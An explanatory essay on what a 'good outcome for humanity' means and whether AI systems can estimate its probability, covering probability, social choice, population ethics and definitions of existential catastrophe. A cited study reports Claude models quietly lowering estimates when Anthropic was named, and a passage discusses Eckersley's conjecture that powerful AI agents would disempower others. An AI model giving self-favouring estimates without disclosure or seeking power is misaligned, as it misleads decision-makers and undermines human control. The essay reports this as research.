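# Defining a good outcome for humanity, and whether AI systems can estimate its probability

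## What the question asks

A government minister might ask an AI system how likely a good outcome for humanity is if the government adopts a certain policy, and get the answer "about 70 percent." The question belongs partly to ethics, the study of what makes one future better than another, and partly to probability theory. It has recently become part of AI research too, because people ask language models, the programs behind chatbots, questions like this and get a number in response.

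The probability of a good outcome for humanity has a meaning only once someone specifies the possible outcomes, which of them are good, and how probable each one is. An outcome here is a whole way the world could go from now on. "Unemployment falls next year" is only an event, and it happens in many outcomes, including some in which everything later goes wrong. Nobody can list outcomes one by one, so any real answer has to group them. The table below does this crudely, with invented figures.

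| Group of outcomes | Probability with the policy | Probability without it | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly everyone lives a long, free and prosperous life | 0.30 | 0.40 | 100 |
| Life goes on about as well as it does today | 0.40 | 0.20 | 60 |
| People live comfortably, but a small elite rules for good | 0.20 | 0.35 | 40 |
| The population collapses and never recovers | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

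If only the top row counts as good, the chance of a good outcome is 30 percent with the policy and 40 percent without it, so the policy looks like a mistake. If life as it is today also counts as good, the figures become 70 and 60, which favour the policy. If everything short of collapse counts, they become 90 and 95, which again count against it. Only the definition of a good outcome changed, while the probability of each row stayed the same. A minister who hears only "70 percent" cannot tell which outcomes the system counted as good, or whether the policy helps, since that also requires the figure without the policy.

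Whether an outcome counts as good depends in large part on welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A nurse who saves hundreds of patients while living in pain and loneliness does a lot of good, but her own welfare may be low. Welfare may not be all that matters, since someone could object to permanent rule by an elite even if it left everybody comfortable.

The expected value of a choice is the average of the values of its possible outcomes (the table's last column), with each value weighted by its probability. With the policy, the expected value is 0.30 × 100 + 0.40 × 60 + 0.20 × 40 + 0.10 × 0 = 62, and without it, 66. So on the middle way of drawing the line, the policy makes a good outcome more likely but has a lower expected value, mostly because it lowers the chance of the best futures and doubles the chance of collapse. Expected value takes into account how good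 or bad each outcome is, which a yes-or-no line ignores, but it requires a number for the worth of each future.

### What the probability could be

"Probability" can mean at least three things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002): a physical tendency, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay; a person's degree of confidence; or the support that evidence gives to a claim. If humanity's future has a physical tendency to go well, nobody knows how to measure it, so an estimate of the probability of a good outcome has to use one of the other two meanings.

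A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. One traditional way to measure it is by the price a person considers fair for a bet. Someone who thinks 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains has a credence of 0.3 in rain. Even a foolish degree of belief counts as a credence, but according to a well-known argument, a person's credences should at least be consistent with each other. For example, someone with a credence of 0.7 that the outcome will be good and 0.5 that it will not would pay $1.20 for two tickets, one that pays a dollar if the outcome is good and one that pays a dollar if it is not. Exactly one ticket will pay, so that person would lose 20 cents whatever happens.

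Evidential probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. In a murder inquiry, the fingerprints may be strong evidence that the gardener did it, while every detective feels sure it was the cook. The evidential probability of the gardener's guilt is then high, but the detectives' credence in it is low. The philosopher Timothy Williamson writes evidential probability as P(h | e), the probability of a hypothesis h given the total evidence e, and starts from a measure of how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation. He declines to say how to measure that initial plausibility, and some philosophers doubt that evidential probabilities exist at all. Still, the minister presumably wants an evidential probability, and the machine's own credence is of interest mainly if it follows the evidence.

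The most familiar way to get a probability is to count cases. An insurer who says that 2 percent of the houses in a district flood each year has counted houses. This method doesn't work for humanity's future, which happens only once. If a probability is the proportion of actual cases, then a coin tossed once that lands heads had a probability of heads of 1, whatever its bias. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises, who identified probabilities with proportions in endless sequences of trials, therefore held that "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person. Nobody has observed a second run of history, so if someone imagines many runs and estimates the share in which things go well, the estimate only reflects what that person already believes.

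Counting similar cases does not solve this problem, because the answer depends on which cases one considers similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man's chance of living to 80, which differs depending on whether one counts males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. One could approach the minister's question by counting past reforms of the same type, technological upheavals or mammal species that died out. Counts like these may help with parts of the question, such as how often a certain kind of treaty breaks down, but someone must then judge how the parts affect the overall answer.

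Treating all possibilities as equally likely doesn't help either, because the result depends on how the possibilities are described. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and nothing else is known about them. If all side lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2. But those same cubes have faces of under a quarter of a square foot, so if all face areas are equally likely, the chance is 1/4. If all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8. Similarly, a good future gets a probability of 1/2 if futures are divided into good and not good, but 1/4 if they are divided into the table's four rows and only the top one counts as good.

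A system is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often such claims turn out to be true. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of a system that assigns 80 percent probability to each of a set of claims, 80 percent of which are true. Frank Ramsey made a similar point in 1926, arguing that a person who habitually judges yellow toadstools unwholesome does best with a credence equal to the share of them that are. There are many yellow toadstools to check, but humanity has only one future. Even a long, good record on elections or exchange rates shows only that a system is calibrated on those subjects, and applying that record to the fate of humanity requires a further assumption that the calibration carries over.

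The best-known number that people attach to the whole future is "p(doom)", a person's probability of catastrophe from AI. The philosophy paper *AI Survival Stories* (2026) defines it as the probability that AI will destroy humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also includes permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization, and notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). Published figures run from close to zero to 99.99 percent, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has offered a figure himself, says that people who do so are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). P(doom) is a credence, and often a loosely held one. Subtracting p(doom) from 100 percent would not give the minister's number, because the 90 percent left after removing the 10 percent for collapse includes the futures under a permanent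 elite. People also usually state p(doom) without a condition, whereas the minister asked about a world in which the government adopts the policy.

### How a language model comes to give a number

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Software picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Keeling and Street describe three ways researchers get a probability for a claim from such a model. The simplest is to ask the model, which writes an answer such as "70%" the same way it writes any other text. Researchers can also ask a question many times and count the answers. If 95 out of 100 name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, they credit the model with about 95 percent confidence in that answer. Or they can ask the model whether the claim is true or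 false and read off the probability it assigns to the token "True".

Each method may fail to measure the model's credences, if it has any. The written number is one random sample, and another might differ. The spread of repeated answers depends on settings that the user chooses, especially the "temperature", which evens out or exaggerates the differences in probability between possible outputs. The same model can therefore look decided or undecided. The spread also shows how often the model gives each answer, which should not be mistaken for how often each future would occur. The probability of the token "True" is the probability that this word comes next, and it is unclear how that relates to confidence in a claim about the world. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, but in 2024 they found the evidence inconclusive, and they take seriously the possibility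 that the methods fail to track those credences.

Later experiments measured how much models' probability estimates vary when the same question is repeated. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), answers to an identical prompt had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on average. That is as large as the difference between 70 and 60 percent that was the reason to prefer the minister's policy. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a version of the p(doom) question to 241 models, five times at each reasoning setting. The median answer was 10 percent. Only about 54 percent of the variation in single answers came from lasting differences between models and settings, and the rest was noise between runs.

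Averaging removes much of that noise. Using the mean of five runs raised Kauk's reliability figure from 0.54 to 0.85. But averaging doesn't change the source of the estimates. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo the training data and adds that "model outputs are not beliefs". About 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

An estimate can also depend on the form of the request. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested small models, reports that stated confidence changed with the answer format. A system that answers "likely" leaves its reader to guess the probability; *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites half a century of research showing that people attach widely varying figures to the same word. Irrelevant details can also affect the estimate. In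 *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues had a user ask how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, while mentioning a possible investment in an AI company. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, and their answers rarely acknowledged this influence. OpenAI's GPT showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini was slightly biased against Google. A minister's question will usually name a government, and perhaps a party, which could bias the estimate in a similar way.

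One can also check whether a model's probabilities agree with each other. Suppose a policy's success depends on a treaty that has a 0.6 chance of holding, and the probability of a good outcome is 0.8 if it holds and 0.3 if it fails. The overall probability of a good outcome must then be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, so a model that gives those figures but answers 0.75 when asked directly is inconsistent. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied this kind of check to seven leading models, asking for each part in a separate conversation. For the two best, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer was on average within 2 percentage points of the one calculated from the parts. Every model did well on problems that stated all the figures and needed only a simple calculation. The minister's question looks much more like the harder items, which described the evidence in words and made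 the claim depend on several linked sub-claims. On those, Gemini 3.8 Flash was off by the equivalent of roughly 15 points near the middle of the scale.

The numbers may still be meaningful. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the probabilities researchers can infer from a model's internal activity generally need only modest adjustment to become coherent, even though nobody explicitly trains models for coherence. The strongest evidence comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, in which Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked for 16 different judgments and decisions on each case. In the most capable models, a single stated probability achieved over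 90 percent of the success of all the remaining answers combined in predicting the others, much as a belief should. But in two models they examined more closely, about half of the variation in answers to the same case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to start with. All three settings also had clear yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, so nobody had to settle a definition first.

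### Four sources of trouble

Even if the minister's system had none of these defects and gave the same well-reasoned number every time, four problems would remain. Solving one would not solve the others, so they are best considered separately.

People's interests conflict even when they agree on every fact. A trade reform, for example, can make a hundred million people richer and close the only factory in a town. People also disagree about values when they have nothing personal at stake. One citizen may be willing to trade some of everyone's freedom for safety, while another would refuse. The word "good" is also vague, so even a person with settled values will find some futures neither clearly good nor clearly not good, such as a world like today's with a little more comfort and surveillance. Evidence is also scarce, because nobody has observed a civilization for a thousand years after it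 adopted the minister's policy.

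## From what is good for each person to what is good for everyone

Suppose the minister's system could predict exactly how every person's life would go in every possible future. It would still need an aggregation rule to work out which futures are good for humanity, because nearly every policy helps some people and hurts others. An aggregation rule turns many people's welfare or preferences into one ranking of outcomes. There are many such rules, and they give different rankings even in simple cases. Several theorems also show that no rule can have all the properties most people would want.

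### Voting on futures

An obvious rule is to let the majority decide. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carla have to choose between an open society with few controls, a secure one with heavy surveillance, and an equal one with high taxes.

| Citizen | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | Open | Secure | Equal |
| Bob | Secure | Equal | Open |
| Carla | Equal | Open | Secure |

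Ann and Carla prefer the open society to the secure one. Ann and Bob prefer the secure society to the equal one. Bob and Carla prefer the equal society to the open one. So a majority puts open above secure, secure above equal, and equal above open. These preferences form a cycle, so there is no best future by majority vote. Whichever society the government picks, two of the three citizens would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

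In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. He set five conditions, given here in the modern form used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014):

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
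- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, the result puts it higher.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences the result always follows, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of any two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two alternatives. Majority voting fails the social ordering condition. The Borda count, which gives points for each place on a voter's list, fails independence. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates ABCD and two others rank them BACD. With four points for first place, three for second and so on, B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter then moves B to the bottom of the list, A wins by 10 to 9, although no voter has changed how they rank A relative to B.

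One way around this is to stop requiring the rule to work for all preferences. If the only question were how much surveillance to have, and everyone liked a level less the further it was from their favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people would always produce a ranking. But whole futures differ in too many ways at once for people's preferences to follow this pattern.

Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use more information. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he allowed the rule to use only rankings, which don't distinguish a mild preference from a matter of life and death. If people instead grade the alternatives on a common scale, from "excellent" to "terrible", ranking the alternatives by their median grade satisfies all of his conditions, reworded for grades. But this only helps if "terrible" means roughly the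 same thing to different people, so it still requires comparisons between people.

### How much to favour the worse off

Suppose such comparisons are possible, and that policy A would give three people welfare of 10 each, while policy B would give them 25, 8 and 4.

| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of welfare | 30 | 37 | B |
| Sum of square roots | 9.49 | 9.83 | B |
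| Sum of natural logarithms | 6.91 | 6.68 | A |
| Welfare of the worst off | 10 | 4 | A |

Utilitarians use the plain sum. The worst-off rule, also called maximin, is associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what people would choose if they did not know their position in society. Prioritarian rules fall between these two and give more weight to gains for people who are worse off. If the rule adds the square roots of people's welfare, a rise from 4 to 9 counts as much as a rise from 9 to 16. If it adds logarithms, doubling someone's welfare counts the same at any level, which gives even more priority to those who have little.

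The square-root rule and the logarithm rule are both prioritarian, yet they pick different policies. An even smaller difference between rules can reverse the choice. B scores higher with cube roots (6.51 to 6.46), but A scores higher with fourth roots (5.335 to 5.332). Hardly anyone's moral convictions are precise enough to choose between cube roots and fourth roots. Two advisers could therefore agree on every fact, and that the worse off deserve priority, yet give the minister opposite advice.

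Which policy ranks higher also depends on how we measure welfare. If one unit of the third person's welfare is really worth three of anyone else's, the sum is 50 under policy A and 45 under policy B, so A now has the higher sum. That change doesn't affect the ranking by the sum of logarithms, because rescaling one person's units adds the same amount to both totals. But the logarithm ranking does depend on where zero is. If everyone is really 10 points better off than the figures above, A gives 20, 20 and 20, B gives 35, 18 and 14, and B has the higher sum of logarithms.

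### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi thought he could show that the plain sum is the right rule. His aggregation theorem is about gambles, meaning choices with uncertain results, and it assumes a fixed group of people. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three premises:

- The overall ranking of gambles, from better to worse, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. Among other things, it has no gaps or cycles, and mixing the same third outcome into two gambles at the same odds never changes which is better.
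- For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person obeys the same axioms.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This premise is known as ex ante Pareto, because it looks at people's prospects before the result is known.

Given the axioms, we can assign each outcome a number for each person, called a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, so that the gamble with the higher expected utility is always better for that person. We can do the same for the world as a whole. Harsanyi concluded that the world's utility is the sum of the individual utilities, provided we choose each person's scale suitably.

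Because of ex ante Pareto, overall utility can depend only on the individual utilities. A fifty-fifty mix of two gambles gives each person the average of their expected utilities under the two gambles, and the same must be true of overall expected utility. Overall utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus possibly a constant.

The proviso about scales matters because a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility has no natural unit. If we double all of Bob's numbers, they describe him equally well, but his weight in the sum doubles. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi therefore established at most a weighted sum with unspecified weights. As the philosopher Nebel explains it, John Broome replies that the comparison comes from the theorem itself, because when we judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than some benefit to another, we are already deciding how the two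 compare. Broome may be right about what such comparisons mean, but this does not help a machine that still has to find the overall ranking, since on his account the weights come from that ranking.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that utility in this technical sense might not be welfare. Suppose each person is indifferent between a sure welfare of 10 and an even chance of 25 or 4, although the gamble has the higher average, 14.5. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of their welfare would be indifferent in this way. If everyone's utility takes this form, adding up utilities means adding up logarithms of welfare, and Harsanyi's own theorem favours policy A in the example above.

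Harsanyi dismissed Sen's distinction as a "camouflage operation". Greaves defends him, arguing that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, so he was entitled to give it one. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) thought Sen's critique still needed a fully formal answer, and added assumptions to the theorem to provide it. Even if Greaves is right about the word, Harsanyi's theorem does not support a system that asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 100 and adds up the ratings, because the theorem requires information about how people rank gambles.

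Mongin and Pivato (2018) warn against confusing this technical dispute with ethical objections to utilitarianism, many of which concern equality. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have welfare of 49 for certain, or toss a coin to decide who gets 90 and who gets 10. The coin toss gives each of them an expected 50, so if welfare is utility, ex ante Pareto requires the coin toss. But however the coin lands, one of them ends up far worse off than the other, and their total welfare is only two points higher. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself therefore has good reason to reject ex ante Pareto.

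The economist Peter Diamond questioned a different premise in 1967, and *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) traces this line of criticism through Sen's later work. Suppose Ann and another patient need the same kidney and would benefit equally. If it is equally good overall whoever gets it, the axioms imply that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Ann, but many people think the coin is fairer. Harsanyi replied in a 1975 paper subtitled "Do Welfare Economists Have a Special Exemption from Bayesian Rationality?" One can also keep the axioms by treating "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" as a different outcome from "Ann gets the kidney", but then the value of an outcome no longer depends only on the patients' welfare.

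Some people would rather give up the intuition. A blog post about the goals of a powerful AI, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, calls the wish for an equality term "untrustworthy" compared with the axioms. That seems too quick, because ex ante Pareto is also an intuition, and many people would doubt it in the case of the coin toss between 90 and 10.

### Who counts as humanity

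All these rules need a list of those whose welfare counts. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed list, but a policy that shapes the long-term future also affects who will be born. People who do not exist yet cannot vote, and someone who will exist only if the policy goes ahead has no level of welfare if it doesn't.

"Humanity" could mean the people alive today, everyone who will ever live, or whatever our descendants turn into. If our descendants redesign their genes until they are no longer the same species, or live as software, a future in which they flourish could count as a good outcome or as human extinction. If the minister's system assigned such futures a probability of 30 percent, how it counted them would change its estimated probability of a good outcome by 30 percentage points.

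Leaving animals out of the definition is a moral choice, even though the word "humanity" seems to exclude them. Suppose a policy raises the welfare of 10 billion people by 1 point each and lowers that of 80 billion farm animals by half a point each. Total human welfare rises by 10 billion points, but if the animals count on the same scale, the combined total falls by 30 billion.

AI systems raise a further problem if any of them can have welfare. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that a future civilisation could make enormous numbers of perfect copies of a digital mind. Counting each copy as much as a person would let whoever runs the most copies dominate any vote or sum of welfare. But if we count none of them and they can suffer, we could judge a future to be good even though most of what exists in it is suffering.

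### More people or better lives

A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes containing different people or different numbers of people. For example, one future might have 10 billion people at welfare 80, and another 100 billion people at welfare 10. A welfare of 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The table's figures for the total and critical-level views are in billions.

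| View | 10 billion at 80 | 100 billion at 10 | Better future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total welfare | 800 | 1,000 | Larger population |
| Average welfare | 80 | 10 | Smaller population |
| Critical level of 1 | 790 | 900 | Larger population |
| Critical level of 5 | 750 | 500 | Smaller population |

On a critical-level view, one subtracts a fixed level from each person's welfare before adding up, so a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds that level. The result in the table reverses when the level is about 2.2, and it is hard to see how anyone could know whether the right level is above or below that.

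The total view implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: however large and happy a population is, some much bigger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Ten billion people at welfare 80 have a total of 800 billion, so 801 billion people at welfare 1 would be better. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, describes such lives with Parfit's image of potatoes and Muzak.

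The average view avoids this but has other unpleasant results. Starting from 10 billion people at 80, adding another 10 billion at 60 lowers the average to 70, while adding half a billion people in misery at −50 lowers it only to about 74. On the average view, then, adding the miserable people is better. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. Critical-level views can lead to it too. With a critical level of 5, adding 100 billion people at welfare 4 lowers total value by 100 billion points, but adding a billion people at −10 lowers it by only 15 billion.

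The average view also makes the value of a new life depend on people the choice does not affect. If the average includes past people, whether a child with welfare of 50 raises or lowers it depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas distinguish views on which the value of a world is the sum of what each life contributes, such as the total and critical-level views, from views on which it is not, such as the average view.

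### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Perhaps philosophers just have not found the right formula yet. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of theorems that make this unlikely. The second is among the simplest, and Thomas (2016), in *Reconstructing Arrhenius’s Impossibility Theorems*, gives a compact version. It has three conditions:

- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone within each has the same welfare, the population with the higher level is better.
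- Dominance addition: if everyone in a population has the same welfare, then raising them all to a higher level and adding people with lives worth living gives a population at least as good as the original.
- Inequality aversion: take any high, middle and low level of welfare, and any number of people at the high level. There is some number of people at the low level for which moving everyone in both groups to the middle level would be at least as good.

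The theorem is that these conditions imply the repugnant conclusion, as long as "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The proof starts with a world of 10 billion people at welfare 80. Raising them to 81 and adding a vast number of people at 1 gives a second world that is at least as good as the first, by dominance addition. Putting everyone at 2 gives a third world that is at least as good as the second, by inequality aversion, if the added group is large enough. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 gives a world that is better than the third, by egalitarian dominance. A vast population at welfare 3 is therefore better than 10 billion people at 80.

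So anyone who rejects the repugnant conclusion must reject one of the conditions, or transitivity. The average view and critical-level views violate dominance addition. Lexical views, on which enough excellent lives outweigh any number of barely good ones, can violate inequality aversion. Baker, a philosopher at Princeton, says lexical views are popular because they avoid the repugnant conclusion, but argues that they clash with how good and bad lives seem to outweigh each other. Doubts about measuring welfare do not help much, since none of the three conditions requires adding or averaging welfare.

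One can also accept the repugnant conclusion. In *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics*, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers agreed that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of population ethics. *Spears & Budolfson, 'Repugnant conclusions'* (2021) argues that every candidate ranking implies some version of the conclusion, so the conclusion cannot help anyone choose between rankings.

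Arrhenius's fifth theorem keeps egalitarian dominance and dominance addition, and adds two conditions on trade-offs between large gains for some people and small losses for others. Together, these four conditions imply the very repugnant conclusion: a world with any number of people in extreme suffering, plus enough people whose lives are barely worth living, is better than a world where everyone's life is excellent. Many people who accept the ordinary repugnant conclusion find this one much harder to accept. However, Thomas found a mistake in the original proof of the sixth theorem, Arrhenius's favourite, and could repair it only by slightly weakening the result.

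The minister may not have to choose among the rival views, because they may all recommend the same policy. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* considers this possibility for climate policy. The views could agree on many policies, but agreement is least likely when the options lead to populations of very different sizes, as in the table above. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2019), in *Population Ethics under Risk*, write that population ethics has mostly ranked outcomes that are certain, although most policy choices involve uncertainty.

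### Value that levels off

On the total view, the best use of resources may be to fill the universe with copies of whichever mind produces welfare most efficiently. MacAskill begins his own proposal with this problem. He finds such a future impoverished and suggests that each additional near-duplicate adds less value than the last.

On MacAskill's view, all possible experiences can be placed on a map, with similar ones close together. Each good experience adds value at its own spot and in a small area around it. More welfare in an area adds more value there, but only up to a limit. The value of a world is the total for its good experiences minus a corresponding total for its bad ones. In the simplest version, the map has nine cells, and an amount x of positive welfare in a cell produces a value of x/(x + 1). One unit gives 0.5, three units give 0.75, and no amount reaches 1. This blocks the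 repugnant conclusion because barely good experiences can add value in only one of the nine cells, so any number of them is worth less than 1, while a varied population with excellent experiences can approach 9.

On this view, value grows almost in proportion to population while the population is small, and levels off once there are enormous numbers of similar experiences. In one of MacAskill's examples, it takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies of one type of experience to get more than halfway to that type's limit. For populations of 10 or 100 billion, the view's rankings would therefore nearly match those of the total view. It would also favor the 100 billion people at welfare 10, if their experiences are about as varied as those of the 10 billion.

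This solution has problems. It depends on the assumption that barely good experiences can light up only a little of the map, and MacAskill acknowledges that one reason to assume this is that it gives the desired result. The solution also implies that a world can be better for everyone in it but worse overall if their lives are too alike. MacAskill considers its treatment of very bad worlds the biggest problem. Once a world contains enough suffering of one kind, more of the same adds almost nothing to its badness, so creating much more of it along with one barely good life could count as an improvement.

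### One exact objective, or an uncertain one

Engineers usually give an AI system an objective function, which scores every outcome and therefore ranks them all. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that this is a mistake for systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives. Any exact ranking of populations must violate at least one of Arrhenius's conditions, and a powerful system would act on that violation wherever it applied.

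Eckersley is less worried about Arrow's theorem, partly because he says it rests on a "need for incentive compatibility" that might not apply to AI. Incentive compatibility, which roughly means that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, is not one of Arrow's five conditions. His better reason is that an AI able to compare welfare between people would not be limited to rankings.

Eckersley argues that the theorems still apply when an AI learns its values from people rather than from a written formula, if what it learns is a complete ranking. Learning from people alive today may also favour their interests over those of future people. Trading off total against average welfare at a fixed rate has a similar problem, because a rate that seems sensible for today's population can make the average irrelevant in a much larger one. Eckersley also considers it irresponsible to simply adopt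 one of the unwelcome conclusions while people disagree so much about which to accept.

Eckersley instead proposes objectives that include uncertainty. One version leaves gaps in the ranking, where neither of two populations is better and they are not equally good either. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in a cycle must be left open, because if only one were, transitivity would settle it from the others.

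Leaving gaps in the ranking does not satisfy Arrhenius's conditions as they stand. Thomas's proof assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive, but not that it ranks every pair of populations. Inequality aversion requires the equal population to be at least as good as the unequal one, so a gap between them already breaks the condition. The theorem still holds if dominance addition is weakened to require only that the enlarged population not be worse. In that case, 10 billion people at welfare 80 are still not at least as good as the vast population at welfare 3. Gaps can satisfy the conditions if all of them are weakened in this way, for example to "the equal population is not worse". That is a real gain, because the system's ranking no longer implies a conclusion that seems monstrous, but the ranking may not determine what the system should do. Eckersley suggests options such as doing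 nothing, asking a human or choosing at random, and admits that none is ideal.

The other version gives each comparison a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that one population is better than another. Here the theorems show how much uncertainty is necessary. In Arrhenius's second theorem, the three conditions and the denial of the repugnant conclusion form a cycle of four requirements, and any complete ranking violates at least one of them. If the system divides its credence among complete rankings, the four probabilities of violation must therefore add up to at least 100 percent. It can put 25 percent on each, or 100 percent on one and nothing on the others, but it cannot get all four below 25 percent. Eckersley's general lower bound on the largest of these probabilities is one divided by the number of steps in the cycle.

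This kind of uncertainty therefore spreads the violation out without removing any of it. It can also bring back Condorcet's cycle. Suppose an AI assigns a probability of one third to each of Ann's, Bob's and Carla's rankings being the correct ranking of futures. It then assigns a probability of two thirds to the open society being better than the secure one, and the same to the secure society being better than the equal one and the equal society being better than the open one. A system that always switches to whatever is probably better would keep cycling through the three. Eckersley suggests acting only when one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and otherwise asking for supervision. Here each society has a one-third chance of being best, so the AI would have to ask a human, who faces the same cycle.

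The AI could instead average the scores that different moral theories give each outcome, weighting each theory by how likely the AI thinks it is to be correct. But that again produces a single complete ranking, which brings back the original problem.

Eckersley also supports uncertainty with two conjectures about power, which the paper does not prove. The first is that powerful agents with exact, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The second seems doubtful, because money, computing power and control over events are useful for almost any objective, so an agent that does not know which objective is right may still have good reason to acquire them.

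A system that only answers questions can tolerate gaps in its ranking of populations more easily than one that acts, because it can report that two populations are unranked, or which one is better on each view. But the minister still has to choose a policy, and when the options differ enough in how many people will live and how well, any consistent way of choosing violates at least one of the conditions.

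## Defining a good or ruined future by how much value it holds

Even if the minister picks one ranking of outcomes and puts a number on the value of each, someone still has to decide how much value a future needs to count as good. Writers on humanity's long-term future have mostly started by defining an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. A good outcome is then any future without one. More recently, some have argued that this standard is far too low.

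### Extinction and actual loss

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) points out that extinction is inevitable, if only because the universe will eventually become unable to support life, so only premature extinction can count. Even premature extinction need not be a catastrophe if humans evolve into another species or move to other planets, and their successors are just as intelligent and capable of feeling.

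Even with these changes, the definition doesn't count a nuclear war after which a small population barely survives forever. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) give the example of a totalitarian regime that rules the world for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If catastrophe means extinction, the eruption is the catastrophe, even though most of the damage happened when the regime took power.

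Greaves therefore looks for a definition that covers any event about as bad as premature extinction. This assumes that premature extinction is enormously bad, which follows naturally from the total view but is less clear if suffering matters much more than happiness.

One definition counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. By this definition, helping a stranger across the road would be an existential catastrophe if it slightly changed who was later born and this led to a permanent world dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds this a little strange but harmless, since nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship and refusing to help might equally have led to disaster.

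### Loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed using expected value instead, so that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of it. Greaves turns this into a formula. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p(·|C)] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p(·|X)])

- V is the value of the way the world turns out.
- p gives the probability of each possible future, on the evidence that a particular person has at a particular time. E[V, p] is the expected value calculated with those probabilities.
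- p(·|C) is what the probabilities become on the supposition that C happens.
- X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity.
- α (alpha) is the fraction of value whose loss makes an event a catastrophe.

The left side is the fall in expected value if C happens. The bracketed term on the right is the fall if humanity dies out now. Greaves suggests setting α at 90 percent and adds that 50 percent would also be reasonable.

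The choice between those two figures can decide whether the minister's policy looks good. Suppose the opening table valued permanent rule by an elite at 20 instead of 40, and collapse at 0, the same as extinction. The expected value with the policy would then be 58. Permanent elite rule would lower it to 20, a loss of about 66 percent, and the loss would be almost the same without the policy. Elite rule therefore counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 50 percent but not if it is 90 percent. As a result, the policy raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 60 to 70 percent when α is 50 percent, but lowers it from 95 to 90 percent when α is 90 percent.

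### News of a disaster and causes of one

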